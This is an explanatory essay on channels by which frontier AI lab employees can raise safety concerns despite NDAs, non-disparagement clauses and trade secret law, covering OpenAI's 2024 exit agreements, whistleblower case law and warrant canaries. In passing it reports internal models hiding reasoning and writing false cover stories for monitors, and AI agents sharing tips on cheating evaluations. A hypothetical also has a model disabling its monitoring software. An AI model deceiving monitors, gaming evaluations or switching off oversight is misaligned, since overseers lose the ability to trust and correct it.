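# Channels for AI lab employees to signal safety concerns under confidentiality duties

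## What lab employees know and what they may not say

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. People who work there can learn of a danger well before anyone outside does. Sometimes the only evidence is in an internal test log or an unreleased model, where outsiders can't see it. Most of these people also owe a confidentiality duty, meaning that a contract, trade secret law, company policy or a government order forbids them to reveal some information. The practical problem is how they can alert an overseer (anyone able to act on a safety concern, such as a regulator, board, legislature or outside assessor) without breaking that duty.

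### What staff can see

Unreleased models are the clearest example of what employees know and outsiders don't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described internal models far more powerful than anything either company offers the public, and said many colleagues no longer believe a safe release is possible. Outsiders see only the glimpses a company chooses to give, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. In reply to Mills, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company may hold back even to its own detriment.

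Test results are just as hard to see from outside. According to the same sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The staff who run those tests know how often this happens and how bad it looks.

Employees may also know about incidents that their company has not disclosed. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents took over a largely dormant German wiki for roughly two months and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is a narrower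 denial than the accusation. No US law obliged the company to disclose the episode. Many other incidents were also under review. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers had tens of thousands to investigate, according to Mills (2026) in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*.

Employees can also tell when a company departs from its published safety commitments. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a routine evaluation finds that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. Unlike the public, the staff know that the company's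 statement is false. Bullock and Arnold add that such conduct might not be illegal, which matters a good deal for the legal protection of whoever reports it.

### What keeps them quiet

Six different things can silence an employee, and they come from different hands.

| Source of silence | Who imposes it | What it forbids | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | The employer, by contract, often on hiring | Revealing non-public information | Damages, a court order, legal fees |
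| Non-disparagement clause | The employer, by contract, on hiring or departure | Criticism of the company, even from public facts | The same, and sometimes the return of money or equity |
| Trade secret law | The legislature; companies sue and prosecutors bring charges | Taking or revealing commercially valuable secrets | Damages; in the US, up to ten years in prison for criminal theft |
| Company policy | Management | Opening or sharing sensitive material without permission | Dismissal |
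| Equity terms | The employer, or the entity that holds the staff's shares | Leaving without signing, or breaking what one signed | Shares that the employee has already earned |
| Government secrecy | The state, through classification or a gag order | Revealing classified information, or the existence of an order | Loss of clearance, prosecution, prison |

People often confuse non-disclosure agreements, which cover information, with non-disparagement clauses, which cover opinion. A former engineer who tells a newspaper that her old employer is reckless, citing only other newspapers, has not broken a non-disclosure agreement, but she may well have broken a non-disparagement clause.

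Google's non-disparagement clause shows how such a term can deter criticism without a lawsuit. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reported on Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company despite a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that Google had already changed the contracts of new hires, while researchers kept demanding changes to the old ones. Their demand makes sense because a promise not to enforce a term leaves it in the contract. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relayed a Washington Post quote from a DeepMind employee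 who thought that even an unenforceable clause was there "to basically intimidate people". Bullock and Arnold, writing as lawyers, similarly think the threat of a suit can deter someone even if the suit would probably fail.

Trade secret law binds even employees who have signed nothing. Company policy is the quickest of the six constraints to apply, because a manager can dismiss someone without going to court. OpenAI cited its policies on sensitive information when it dismissed three researchers in 2026. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say the company punished them for speaking up about safety. Equity terms mainly give a company leverage to enforce the other duties, and this leverage is strong because shares often make up most of a technology worker's pay.

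Government secrecy is the one confidentiality duty that the employer cannot waive. It has become more relevant as the companies take on military work. Breese notes that in April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. If such work involves classified material, the staff who handle it owe secrecy to the government as well as to Google. The government can similarly bind a company with a gag order, which forbids the recipient to reveal having received it.

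### The OpenAI exit agreements

The best-documented case of these pressures acting together dates from 2024. Staff who resigned from OpenAI (2024) received a letter and a contract titled "General Release". The letter gave anyone with vested units, which are shares in the business that the employee has already earned, 60 days to sign a release or lose the units. The contract listed keeping those units as what the employee got in return for signing, even though the employee already owned them.

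The signer took on several obligations:

- To keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family.
- To keep all proprietary information confidential, a category that took in trade secrets and computer programs but also policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies".
- To make no disparaging or derogatory statement about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation, with no end date.
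- To give up a long list of legal claims against the company, including whistleblowing claims.

A signer who breached the contract risked damages, a court order, legal fees and the loss of the equity, and disputes went to private arbitration. The contract did allow employees to give information to state and federal agencies, and its wording about harming the company's reputation arguably permitted sober criticism. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, read it more strictly. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account that the agreement forbade criticism for life and that even acknowledging it was a violation.

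That secrecy term explains why so few outsiders had heard of the agreement, though more than 500 people may have signed it. It came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, focusing on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, he confirmed his refusal in an online comment on 11 May and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future. He added that he still could not say everything, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied.

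Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer had told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox responded with incorporation documents from April 2023 that he had signed. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told former employees that it would cancel no vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers, and Anthropic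 removed similar terms from its own severance agreements that summer. Whistleblowers took the matter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July. Bullock and Arnold observe that none of this changed the law, so OpenAI or any other AI company remained free to propose the same terms again.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to share it with governments and have none to share it with civil society. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, in their view,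 because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
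3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those same bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The fourth request went furthest, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. They said employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public until then. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Google did not respond to press enquiries.

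The non-disparagement clause drew most of the attention in 2024, but it may not have been the main constraint. Beth Barnes signed the exit agreement when she left OpenAI and later founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. She wrote afterwards that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, but that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to criticise the companies honestly outside a small trusted circle. Her top reason was ordinary confidentiality agreements. These already covered anything a person saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public facts. Her second reason was the companies' informal power. A company can become less willing to collaborate on research, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She also mentioned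 wanting to be a neutral expert rather than a campaigner.

This is one person's account, and METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, so informal pressure may matter more to her than to most. Someone with 85% of the family's wealth at stake might rank things differently. But her first point follows from the contracts, and Kokotajlo's position supports it. He turned down the exit agreement and kept his freedom to criticise, but still could not say what he had seen. Removing every non-disparagement clause in the industry would not solve that problem.

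### What secrecy protects

The companies have good reasons to keep secrets, including safety. An employee who publicly describes a weak point in the company's servers raises a valid concern but also helps anyone who wants to steal the model. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a full account of the alarming evaluation would include the prompts that defeat the safeguards and perhaps the attack plans. Commercial secrets also deserve some protection. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors with impunity. If the secret is a training method, a competitor could use it to build the same dangerous system. The companies also hold information that belongs to customers and suppliers.

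Security and fair competition justify only some of the secrecy these contracts require. It is hard to see how either justifies secrecy about a company's "philosophies", or about the mere fact that it skipped a test it had promised to run. The contracts probably bar employees from sharing a good deal of what an overseer needs to know, even though neither reason requires keeping it secret.

### Four tests for a channel

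A channel for safety concerns must therefore give an overseer enough information to act on while revealing little that is legitimately secret. It must protect the sender from informal retaliation as well as lawsuits. It must also be hard to fake or suppress, so that a rival or a crank cannot easily raise a false alarm and the company cannot quietly shut the channel down.

These demands conflict. Suppose, in a hypothetical company of 3,000 people, that nine have seen a worrying test result. If one of them quotes the result in a report, a regulator knows what to ask for, but the company can narrow its search for the source to nine people. A report that says only "something is wrong" could have come from anyone at the company, but it gives the regulator nothing to act on. Anonymity also makes reports easier to fake, since an overseer who cannot tell who sent a message may not know whether the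 sender ever worked at the company. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was a signal of sorts, and it met only some of these demands. Few people would fake a gesture that might cost them nearly $2 million, and it revealed no technical secrets, but it told outsiders very little about what was wrong inside OpenAI and did nothing to protect him.

Four mechanisms balance confidentiality against the need to raise safety concerns in different ways. A warrant canary is a regularly repeated statement that something has not happened. If the statement stops appearing, that suggests the event has happened. An attestation is a signed statement, made on a fixed schedule, that certain facts hold or that the signer knows of no exception. An escrowed disclosure is a report that an employee leaves with a third party, who releases it only when a stated event occurs, such as the arrival of a second matching report.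 Rules on designated recipients name the people or offices to whom an employee may disclose confidential information.

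## What counts as breaking a confidentiality duty

An employee who uses any of these mechanisms risks the company treating the signal itself as a breach. In the US, most such disputes fall under contract law and trade secret law. California's rules matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. To win a contract claim in California, a company must prove that a contract existed, that the company met its own obligations or had an excuse for not doing so, that the employee broke the contract, and that the breach harmed the company.

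### What the clauses cover

Two agreements that ended up in court show how broad such clauses can be. BofI, a San Diego bank, had its internal auditor Charles Erhart promise not to "use, publish or disclose" its trade secrets or confidential information "in any manner whatsoever", unless his work required it or the bank agreed in writing. As the US District Court for the Southern District of California noted in *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the agreement defined confidential information as information "proprietary and confidential in nature", which is nearly circular. General Dynamics C4 Systems, a technology company that serves the military, barred staff from disclosing or using confidential information except as their duties required. They also needed a corporate officer's written consent to take such material off the premises. Judge Gould quoted these terms in *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics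 C4 Systems* (2011).

Both clauses forbid use as well as disclosure, and the second forbids removal too. An employee can therefore break them without telling anyone anything.

Many agreements also forbid staff to disclose information "directly or indirectly". This plainly covers passing a secret on through a friend, and plausibly covers a hint specific enough for the listener to work out the rest. Suppose a reporter asks an engineer whether her company's new model failed its bioweapons test, and she replies, "I'd keep asking about that." She has more or less confirmed that it did, without saying so. If she had said only that the company's direction worried her, her opinion would have revealed no particular fact, though a non-disparagement clause might still cover it.

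Employees have had limited success in challenging such clauses as too broad. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc*, Judge Bashant (2020) rejected the argument that the whole BofI agreement was void because it was too broad. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported a more encouraging decision from September 2020, when a California appeal court let three current and former Google employees challenge the company's confidentiality agreement as unlawfully broad. The court split 2–1 and decided only that the challenge could go ahead.

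Trade secret law covers less than the contract does. In California, a trade secret must have economic value because other people don't know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A training method fits that definition more easily than the bare fact that a model failed a safety test, although a competitor might learn something from knowing which approach went wrong. A vague signal is therefore more likely to breach the contract than to violate trade secret law.

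### Silence, withdrawn statements and resignations

Very few court decisions address whether someone can disclose a fact without stating it. The leading disputes between employees and companies concern copied documents and explicit reports, and private arbitration keeps many cases out of the law reports. Any answer has to rest on general contract principles, and a judge could reasonably disagree with it.

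An employee who says nothing is doing what the contract requires, unless she has agreed with someone in advance what her silence will mean. For example, an engineer might promise to text a reporter every Friday unless a model fails its test. A court would probably treat a missed text as a disclosure, because the reporter learns as much from it as from a written statement, and the prior arrangement proves that the engineer intended this.

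It is harder to judge whether withdrawing a statement breaks a confidentiality duty. Suppose a researcher posts every month that she knows of no unresolved failure in her company's safety tests, and then stops. Readers may infer a failure, but she may have changed teams, gone on leave or lost interest. The withdrawal looks more like a disclosure when the statement is more specific and there are fewer innocent reasons for dropping it.

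Even before the researcher stops posting, each post that says "no unresolved failures" could be a breach unless the company has approved it, because the statement reveals information about internal tests. If the company has approved the posts on terms that let her stop whenever the statement is no longer true, it will find it much harder to complain when she stops.

The company might argue instead that she used confidential information when she decided to stop posting. Taken literally, a ban on "use" would also forbid her from resigning over what she had learned, and a court would probably hesitate to go that far. In principle, the company could write a contract that obliged her to keep posting, because the constitutional limits on compelled speech bind the government, not private employers. But a court would have good reason not to enforce a term that required her to publish something both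 sides knew to be false.

US professional rules for lawyers offer a rough analogy. A lawyer who discovers that a client is committing fraud can withdraw, announce the withdrawal and disown an earlier document without explaining why. Lawyers call this a "noisy withdrawal", and everyone understands that outsiders will draw conclusions from it. But the rules specifically permit lawyers to do this, and an engineer's employment contract usually contains no such permission.

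Resignations reveal even less, because people leave jobs for many reasons. If five members of one safety team leave in the same week, outsiders will learn more, but it is hard to point to any one of them who has disclosed anything. The ordinary rules on disclosure apply to what departing employees say about their reasons for leaving.

### When courts refuse to enforce the contract

An employee who has plainly disclosed confidential information may still have a defence, because courts will not fully enforce a contract that offends public policy. California judges often apply section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law from 1981. Under that section, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so or if a public policy against enforcement "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it in the circumstances.

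A judge first identifies the interests that enforcing the contract would protect, then looks for a public policy against enforcement. That policy must come from something definite, such as a statute, a regulation or an earlier decision. The judge then weighs the two. The policy must clearly outweigh the interests in enforcement, a standard that favours the company. The employee also has the burden of proof, and California courts have warned that judges should void a contract only where the case is free from doubt.

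The defence works best when a company tries to keep information from a regulator. The court in *Erhart* relied on *Cariveau v. Halferty*, a California appeal decision from 2000. A securities agent had steered a client into unsuitable investments, and agreed to return her money only if she promised not to tell anyone, including regulators. The client later wrote to the agent's employer. He lost his job, the industry's self-regulatory body punished him, and he sued her for breach of contract. The only interest he could cite for the clause was the general value of settling disputes. The court weighed this against the national policy of honest securities markets and refused to enforce the clause.

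The Federal Bar Association (2016) describes a similar result in *Grandeau v. Cancer Treatment Centers of America*. An employee who kept the company's records gave documents to the government in response to a federal subpoena, without telling her employer. The company sued her for breach of confidentiality but eventually conceded that its agreement could not override the policy of protecting people who report fraud against the government.

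BofI had a stronger case than either of those plaintiffs. Erhart believed, among other things, that the bank had not fully answered a subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He contacted the SEC and the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The court accepted that the confidentiality agreement served legitimate interests in freedom of contract, trade secrets, customers' privacy and the bank's other confidential business. But the court held that the bank could not enforce the agreement against his reports to the two agencies, because state and federal whistleblower laws clearly outweighed those interests and an SEC rule separately barred the bank from using the agreement to obstruct reports to the SEC.

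That ruling did not free Erhart from the contract altogether. The court considered each of his actions separately, including copying files, emailing a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers to his mother for safekeeping, and allegedly talking to the press. *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017) reports that the court did not protect leaks to the media, but applied the public policy exception to the complaint he filed in open court.

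A public policy defence also requires a policy that covers the information disclosed. FindLaw's *Sanchez v. County of San Bernadino* (2009) summarises another California appeal, in which the employer, a county government, had broken the confidentiality term in a severance agreement. The county's public policy defence failed because it had a legal duty to make the agreement itself public, but not to reveal the events that led to it. The court added that the county had signed away any free-speech right to talk about those events. A court could well reject a lab employee's First Amendment defence for the same reason if she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

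### Narrow reports and bulk copying

Mary Cafasso, chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, suspected the company of hiding new inventions from the Army, which had rights to use them. After she learned that she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, or tens of thousands of pages. She chose them by skimming file names. If something looked relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The files included messages to and from the company's lawyers, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

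She then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people bring fraud cases on the government's behalf, and the company countersued for breach of contract. Gould saw "some merit" in a public policy exception for people in her position but did not decide whether to adopt one. He wrote that even if the exception existed, it could not cover copying on this scale, because any employee who later filed such a suit could then ignore a confidentiality agreement. An employee relying on the exception would have to show that taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue the claim.

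Other courts have disagreed about copying documents, partly because the employees took different amounts. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia, applying California law, enforced the confidentiality agreement and said that whistleblowing did not entitle staff to take "a wheelbarrow full" of company documents. In *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012), a California federal court protected employees who had taken only documents relevant to the fraud they alleged. The *Erhart* court asked for the same kind of justification as in Gould. According to the law firm Berger Montague (2017), the court also recognised that an employee may need to copy documents that the company might otherwise destroy before an investigation begins.

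The balancing test explains this pattern. A document that proves the wrongdoing favors the employee, while an irrelevant one favors only the company, because it exposes customers, colleagues or commercial secrets without helping the regulator. Selecting documents carefully also shows why the employee took them. Cafasso damaged her position further by refusing to identify which of her thousands of documents supported her claim.

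An AI company employee can much more easily defend sharing a short account of one test result, with its date and the location of the record, than exporting the whole evaluation folder, including the attack prompts. Erhart's first written report to his regulator was about 10 to 15 pages long, although he later handed over bank records too.

### The Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity

Congress created a more definite protection in 2016 with the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which added an immunity to section 1833 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Exceptions to prohibitions*). A person who meets its conditions cannot be held criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law. There are two ways to qualify.

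| | Report to an official or lawyer | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it | A federal, state or local government official, or an attorney | The court |
| In what manner | In confidence; an official may receive it directly or indirectly | Under seal, so that the public cannot read it |
| For what purpose | Solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | As part of a complaint or other document in a lawsuit or similar proceeding |

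The list of recipients leaves out reporters, campaign groups and outside assessors such as METR, unless the assessor is a government official. It probably also leaves out foreign officials, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. The word "indirectly" may allow an employee to reach a US official through an intermediary, but the disclosure still has to be in confidence.

An employee can meet the purpose condition even if her suspicion of a violation turns out to be wrong. But she must act "solely" to report or investigate the suspected violation, and a company could argue that she had a second purpose if she also wanted to slow down a product launch.

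Other paragraphs of the same provision, printed in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, extend the protection to contractors and consultants. They also let an employee who sues over retaliation give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court, if she files it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy document that explains how to report a suspected violation. An employer that does neither cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees if it later sues that employee under the federal trade secret statute.

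The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a restricted system to get the evidence. Its text covers liability under trade secret law but does not mention contracts. An employee who gives an agency confidential information may therefore escape a trade secret claim and still need the public policy defence against a contract claim.

### Dangers that break no law

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and the public policy defence usually relies on whistleblower statutes that protect reports of violations. Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that California's general whistleblower statute, then the most important protection for staff at frontier AI companies, was also limited to reports of violations. In their hypothetical about the model that can plan cyberattacks, an employee fired for confidentially reporting the test results to the right agency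 might have had no legal recourse.

Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to California employment law, summarises a relevant comment from *Foley v. Interactive Data*, a 1988 California Supreme Court case. An employee had told management that a colleague was suspected of embezzlement at a previous job. The court saw no public policy at stake, partly because the employer and employee could lawfully have agreed to keep the colleague's history secret. A company could make the same argument about a dangerous but lawful model. An employee could reply that a threat to many people's lives is a public matter in a way that one colleague's past is not, but would need a statute or a decision to support that.

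Some other workers don't face this difficulty. One of the banking statutes that Erhart invoked protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold point to similar rules for federal employees and for railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. Newer statutes written for AI companies give lab staff some of this protection.

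Even without those statutes, the gap may be narrower than it looks, because an employee needs only to suspect illegal conduct. If a company has misdescribed its test results to investors or customers, she may reasonably suspect fraud and can take that to an official, which the danger alone would not let her do. Whether conduct is legal can also stay unclear for years. Bullock and Arnold note that the file-sharing service Napster began in 1999, but the Supreme Court did not settle the legal position of its successors until 2005.

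### What a company can do about a breach

A company's first remedy is often an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. General Dynamics noticed Cafasso's copying within days of her departure and obtained a temporary order that she return the files. It later won a permanent injunction and part of its attorneys' fees. Gould took seriously her argument that fee awards might frighten off other whistleblowers, but he upheld this one because it covered only the contract dispute, not her fraud claim.

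Damages are harder to prove when the employee has not sold or published anything, but a company can point to the cost of its own investigation. BofI hired a digital forensics firm to examine Erhart's laptop and other devices. Bashant accepted that a jury could count this cost as damage on the bank's negligence claim, and left damages on the contract claim to the jury as well. She also noted that California employees, even junior ones, generally owe their employer a duty of loyalty. That duty includes not using or communicating confidential information for their own or someone else's purposes.

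Many of these disputes never reach a public court. Californians can generally sign away their right to a judge and jury, according to Seyfarth. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements did this by sending disputes to private arbitration. An arbitrator can consider the same defences as a judge, but usually decides in private and sets no precedent for later employees.

The most immediate threat is dismissal. Most US employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, without proving or even alleging a breach of contract. BofI dismissed Erhart in June 2015, three months after he went to the regulators, and gave his absence from work as the reason. He had been on medical leave, and the bank had not told him that the leave had expired.

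The US District Court for the Southern District of California recounted in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2023) that a jury rejected all six of the bank's claims against Erhart, including breach of contract, and awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation. But the trial took place seven years after his dismissal, and he could not recover lost wages because he had failed to give the bank an estimate of them before trial. Because juries do not issue written opinions, the verdict also does not settle which of his acts the contract could lawfully have forbidden.

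California limits at-will dismissal. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Another Setback for Non-Competition Clauses*, an appeal court held in *D'Sa v. Playhut* that an employer violates public policy if it fires someone for refusing to sign an unlawful term. The term in that case was a ban on working for competitors, included in a confidentiality agreement. This protection does not cover an employee who refuses a harsh but lawful term.

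### One employee, five choices

A hypothetical case shows how the rules combine. A safety engineer in San Francisco works at will and has signed a clause like BofI's. In 12 of 100 trials, her company's new model switched off the software that monitors it. The company has told its customers that this has never happened in testing. She works on the test legitimately, and every month, with the company's permission, she posts that she knows of no unresolved safety failure.

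If she says nothing about the test, even when a friend asks how work is going, she has broken no promise of confidentiality. But if she lets her monthly post keep running, she is now publishing something she knows to be false.

The law is unsettled on whether withdrawing the post breaches her duty. The company can argue that not posting is a "manner" of disclosing a failure. She can answer that the company approved the statement, that she could not honestly repeat it, and that readers have learned nothing about the model or the trials. She would have a reasonable chance in court, but her job is much less secure, because the company can dismiss her without winning that argument.

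Telling her own lawyer is safer. She suspects the company has deceived its customers, so a confidential conversation to investigate that suspicion fits the trade secret immunity well. Her contract may not make an exception for lawyers, but the lawyer must keep what she says confidential, and a court would be unlikely to punish her for asking whether she may lawfully speak. She should describe the result and leave the files where they are until the lawyer has advised her.

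An employee's confidential report to a state or federal official with power over deceptive business practices has the strongest legal support of any outside disclosure, if it concerns the company's false claim to customers about the test. The immunity covers the trade secrets in the report, and *Erhart* supports her against a contract claim. If the company had made no claim about the test, she would have a danger to report but perhaps no violation. Without a newer AI-specific statute, she could then lose the immunity, most of the public policy defence and any remedy for dismissal.

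If she tells a reporter, she has almost none of this protection, even if everything she says is true and the company has broken the law. The immunity does not cover leaks to the press, and the *Erhart* court refused to protect them. The same facts might reach the newspapers lawfully if she sued the company for retaliation and described them in her complaint, with any trade secrets under seal. *The New York Times* reported Erhart's allegations the day after he sued, and shares in the bank's parent company fell 30%.

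## Warrant canaries under surveillance gag orders

The engineer's monthly post is based on the warrant canary, which internet companies use to work around gag orders. The companies regularly state that they have received no secret demand for customers' data, and stop when they receive one. Librarians used an early version in 2002, when they put up signs telling visitors that the FBI had not been there and to watch for the signs' removal. The cloud storage company rsync.net began publishing the first commercial canary in 2006.

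### From the letter to the lapse

The best-known secret demand is the national security letter, which the FBI can send to a phone or internet company without first asking a judge. It covers names, addresses and billing records, but not the content of messages. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) reports that the FBI issued more than 15,000 letters seeking information on Americans in 2012. A letter can come with a gag order if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or diplomacy, or put someone's safety at risk. The company may then consult a lawyer, but it may not "disclose to any person" that the FBI has asked for the records.

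Reddit's is the standard example of a canary that was removed. In January 2015 Reddit published a report on the 55 requests for user data it had received the year before. The report also stated that, as of 29 January 2015, Reddit had never received a national security letter, an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) or any other classified request, according to *Bye-Bye Birdie* (2016) from the law and policy site Just Security. The next annual report, published at the end of March 2016, omitted that statement. When users asked about it, chief executive Steve Huffman replied, "I've been advised not to say anything one way or the other", according to Sophos' *Reddit's warrant canary is now pushing up the daisies* (2016). Most readers concluded that a secret request had arrived since the previous report. They assumed that Reddit would have repeated the statement if it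 were still true, and that a gag order was the most likely reason for dropping it.

If a canary has no expiry date, the company has to take the statement down to send the signal. Other canaries carry a date and a promised schedule, so the company only has to avoid publishing the next one. This difference could matter in court, because the government could preserve an undated canary by ordering the company to leave a web page alone, but to preserve a dated one it would have to make somebody write and date a new false statement. The computer maker Purism relies on expiry, and its *Warrant Canary* (2026) tells users to assume the worst if a statement is overdue. The data company Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026) warns more cautiously that a missing, expired or reworded statement may be a signal.

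Some companies also sign their canaries cryptographically. Every week rsync.net publishes a list of the warrants and subpoenas it has received at each of four locations, together with news headlines and sports scores. The message of 9 November 2026 lists no warrants or subpoenas. The signature shows that the message came from someone who held the company's private key, and the headlines show that nobody wrote it weeks in advance. But rsync.net admits in *Warrant Canary* (2026) that neither measure would stop someone from forcing the company to sign a false message. In 2014 SpiderOak, another storage company, tried to make that harder by requiring signatures from three people in different places.

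Publishing a canary more often gives readers earlier warning but leaves the company less time to get legal advice. *What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, recommends a gap of at least a few months between the period a statement covers and its publication, so that a court can rule before the next statement is due. With a yearly canary like Reddit's, users could wait more than a year for a sign of a gag order.

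### Forcing a company to lie

The legal argument for canaries relies on the difference between stopping speech and forcing it. A gag order stops a company from disclosing a surveillance demand, but to keep the canary in place the government would have to make the company publish something false, and US constitutional law restricts compelled speech. EFF cites a case in which a court held that New Hampshire could not make its citizens display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. Courts sometimes allow compelled commercial statements, such as health warnings on cigarette packs, but they have tended to require at least that the statement be true. As of April 2014, EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech.

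A few judges have suggested that forced speech is worse than forced silence. Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* (2014) quotes a 2011 opinion by Judge Robert Sack, who thought the Constitution might limit forcing people to speak more strictly than forcing them to stay silent. He wrote that Galileo's dispute with the Church would probably be less infamous if the Church had merely forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of making him declare publicly that the sun goes round the earth.

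Rebecca Wexler, then a Yale law student, developed the most detailed version of the argument. It depends on strict scrutiny, the test US courts apply to the most suspect limits on speech. The government must prove that a measure serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Outside commercial speech, courts already apply this test when the government forces someone to make a true statement for the sake of its message. Wexler reasoned that a forced lie should face at least the same test, since the government would want the false canary published so that readers would believe it.

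Wexler also thought the government would find it hard to show that a forced lie was narrowly tailored. The government already let some companies report the number of secret orders they received in broad ranges, so it could offer a canary publisher the same option instead of making it lie. The government could reply that switching from "none" to a range would reveal that the first order had arrived. Wexler acknowledged this, but thought the narrow tailoring of a forced lie would still be easier to dispute than that of an ordinary gag.

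Wexler's argument would become moot if courts treated gag orders as classic prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance and that courts presume to be unconstitutional. If courts then struck the gag orders down, companies could announce the letters openly and would not need canaries. If courts upheld the gag orders under this test, one of the hardest in free speech law, Wexler expected the same judges to allow a compelled false canary too. Her argument is therefore most useful if courts review gag orders leniently but forced lies strictly.

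Sceptics object more simply that a lapse planned as a message is a disclosure. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "this sort of high-school trick won't fool judges for a minute", though he conceded that canaries seemed to be working so far. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike reported in 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted expected a dropped canary to have much the same legal consequences as an outright announcement. The wording of the gag statute supports them, because it forbids disclosure without specifying the means. A company that has told its users what a missing statement will mean can hardly claim that removing the statement disclosed nothing. The same difficulty arises in contract law when two people agree in advance what silence will mean.

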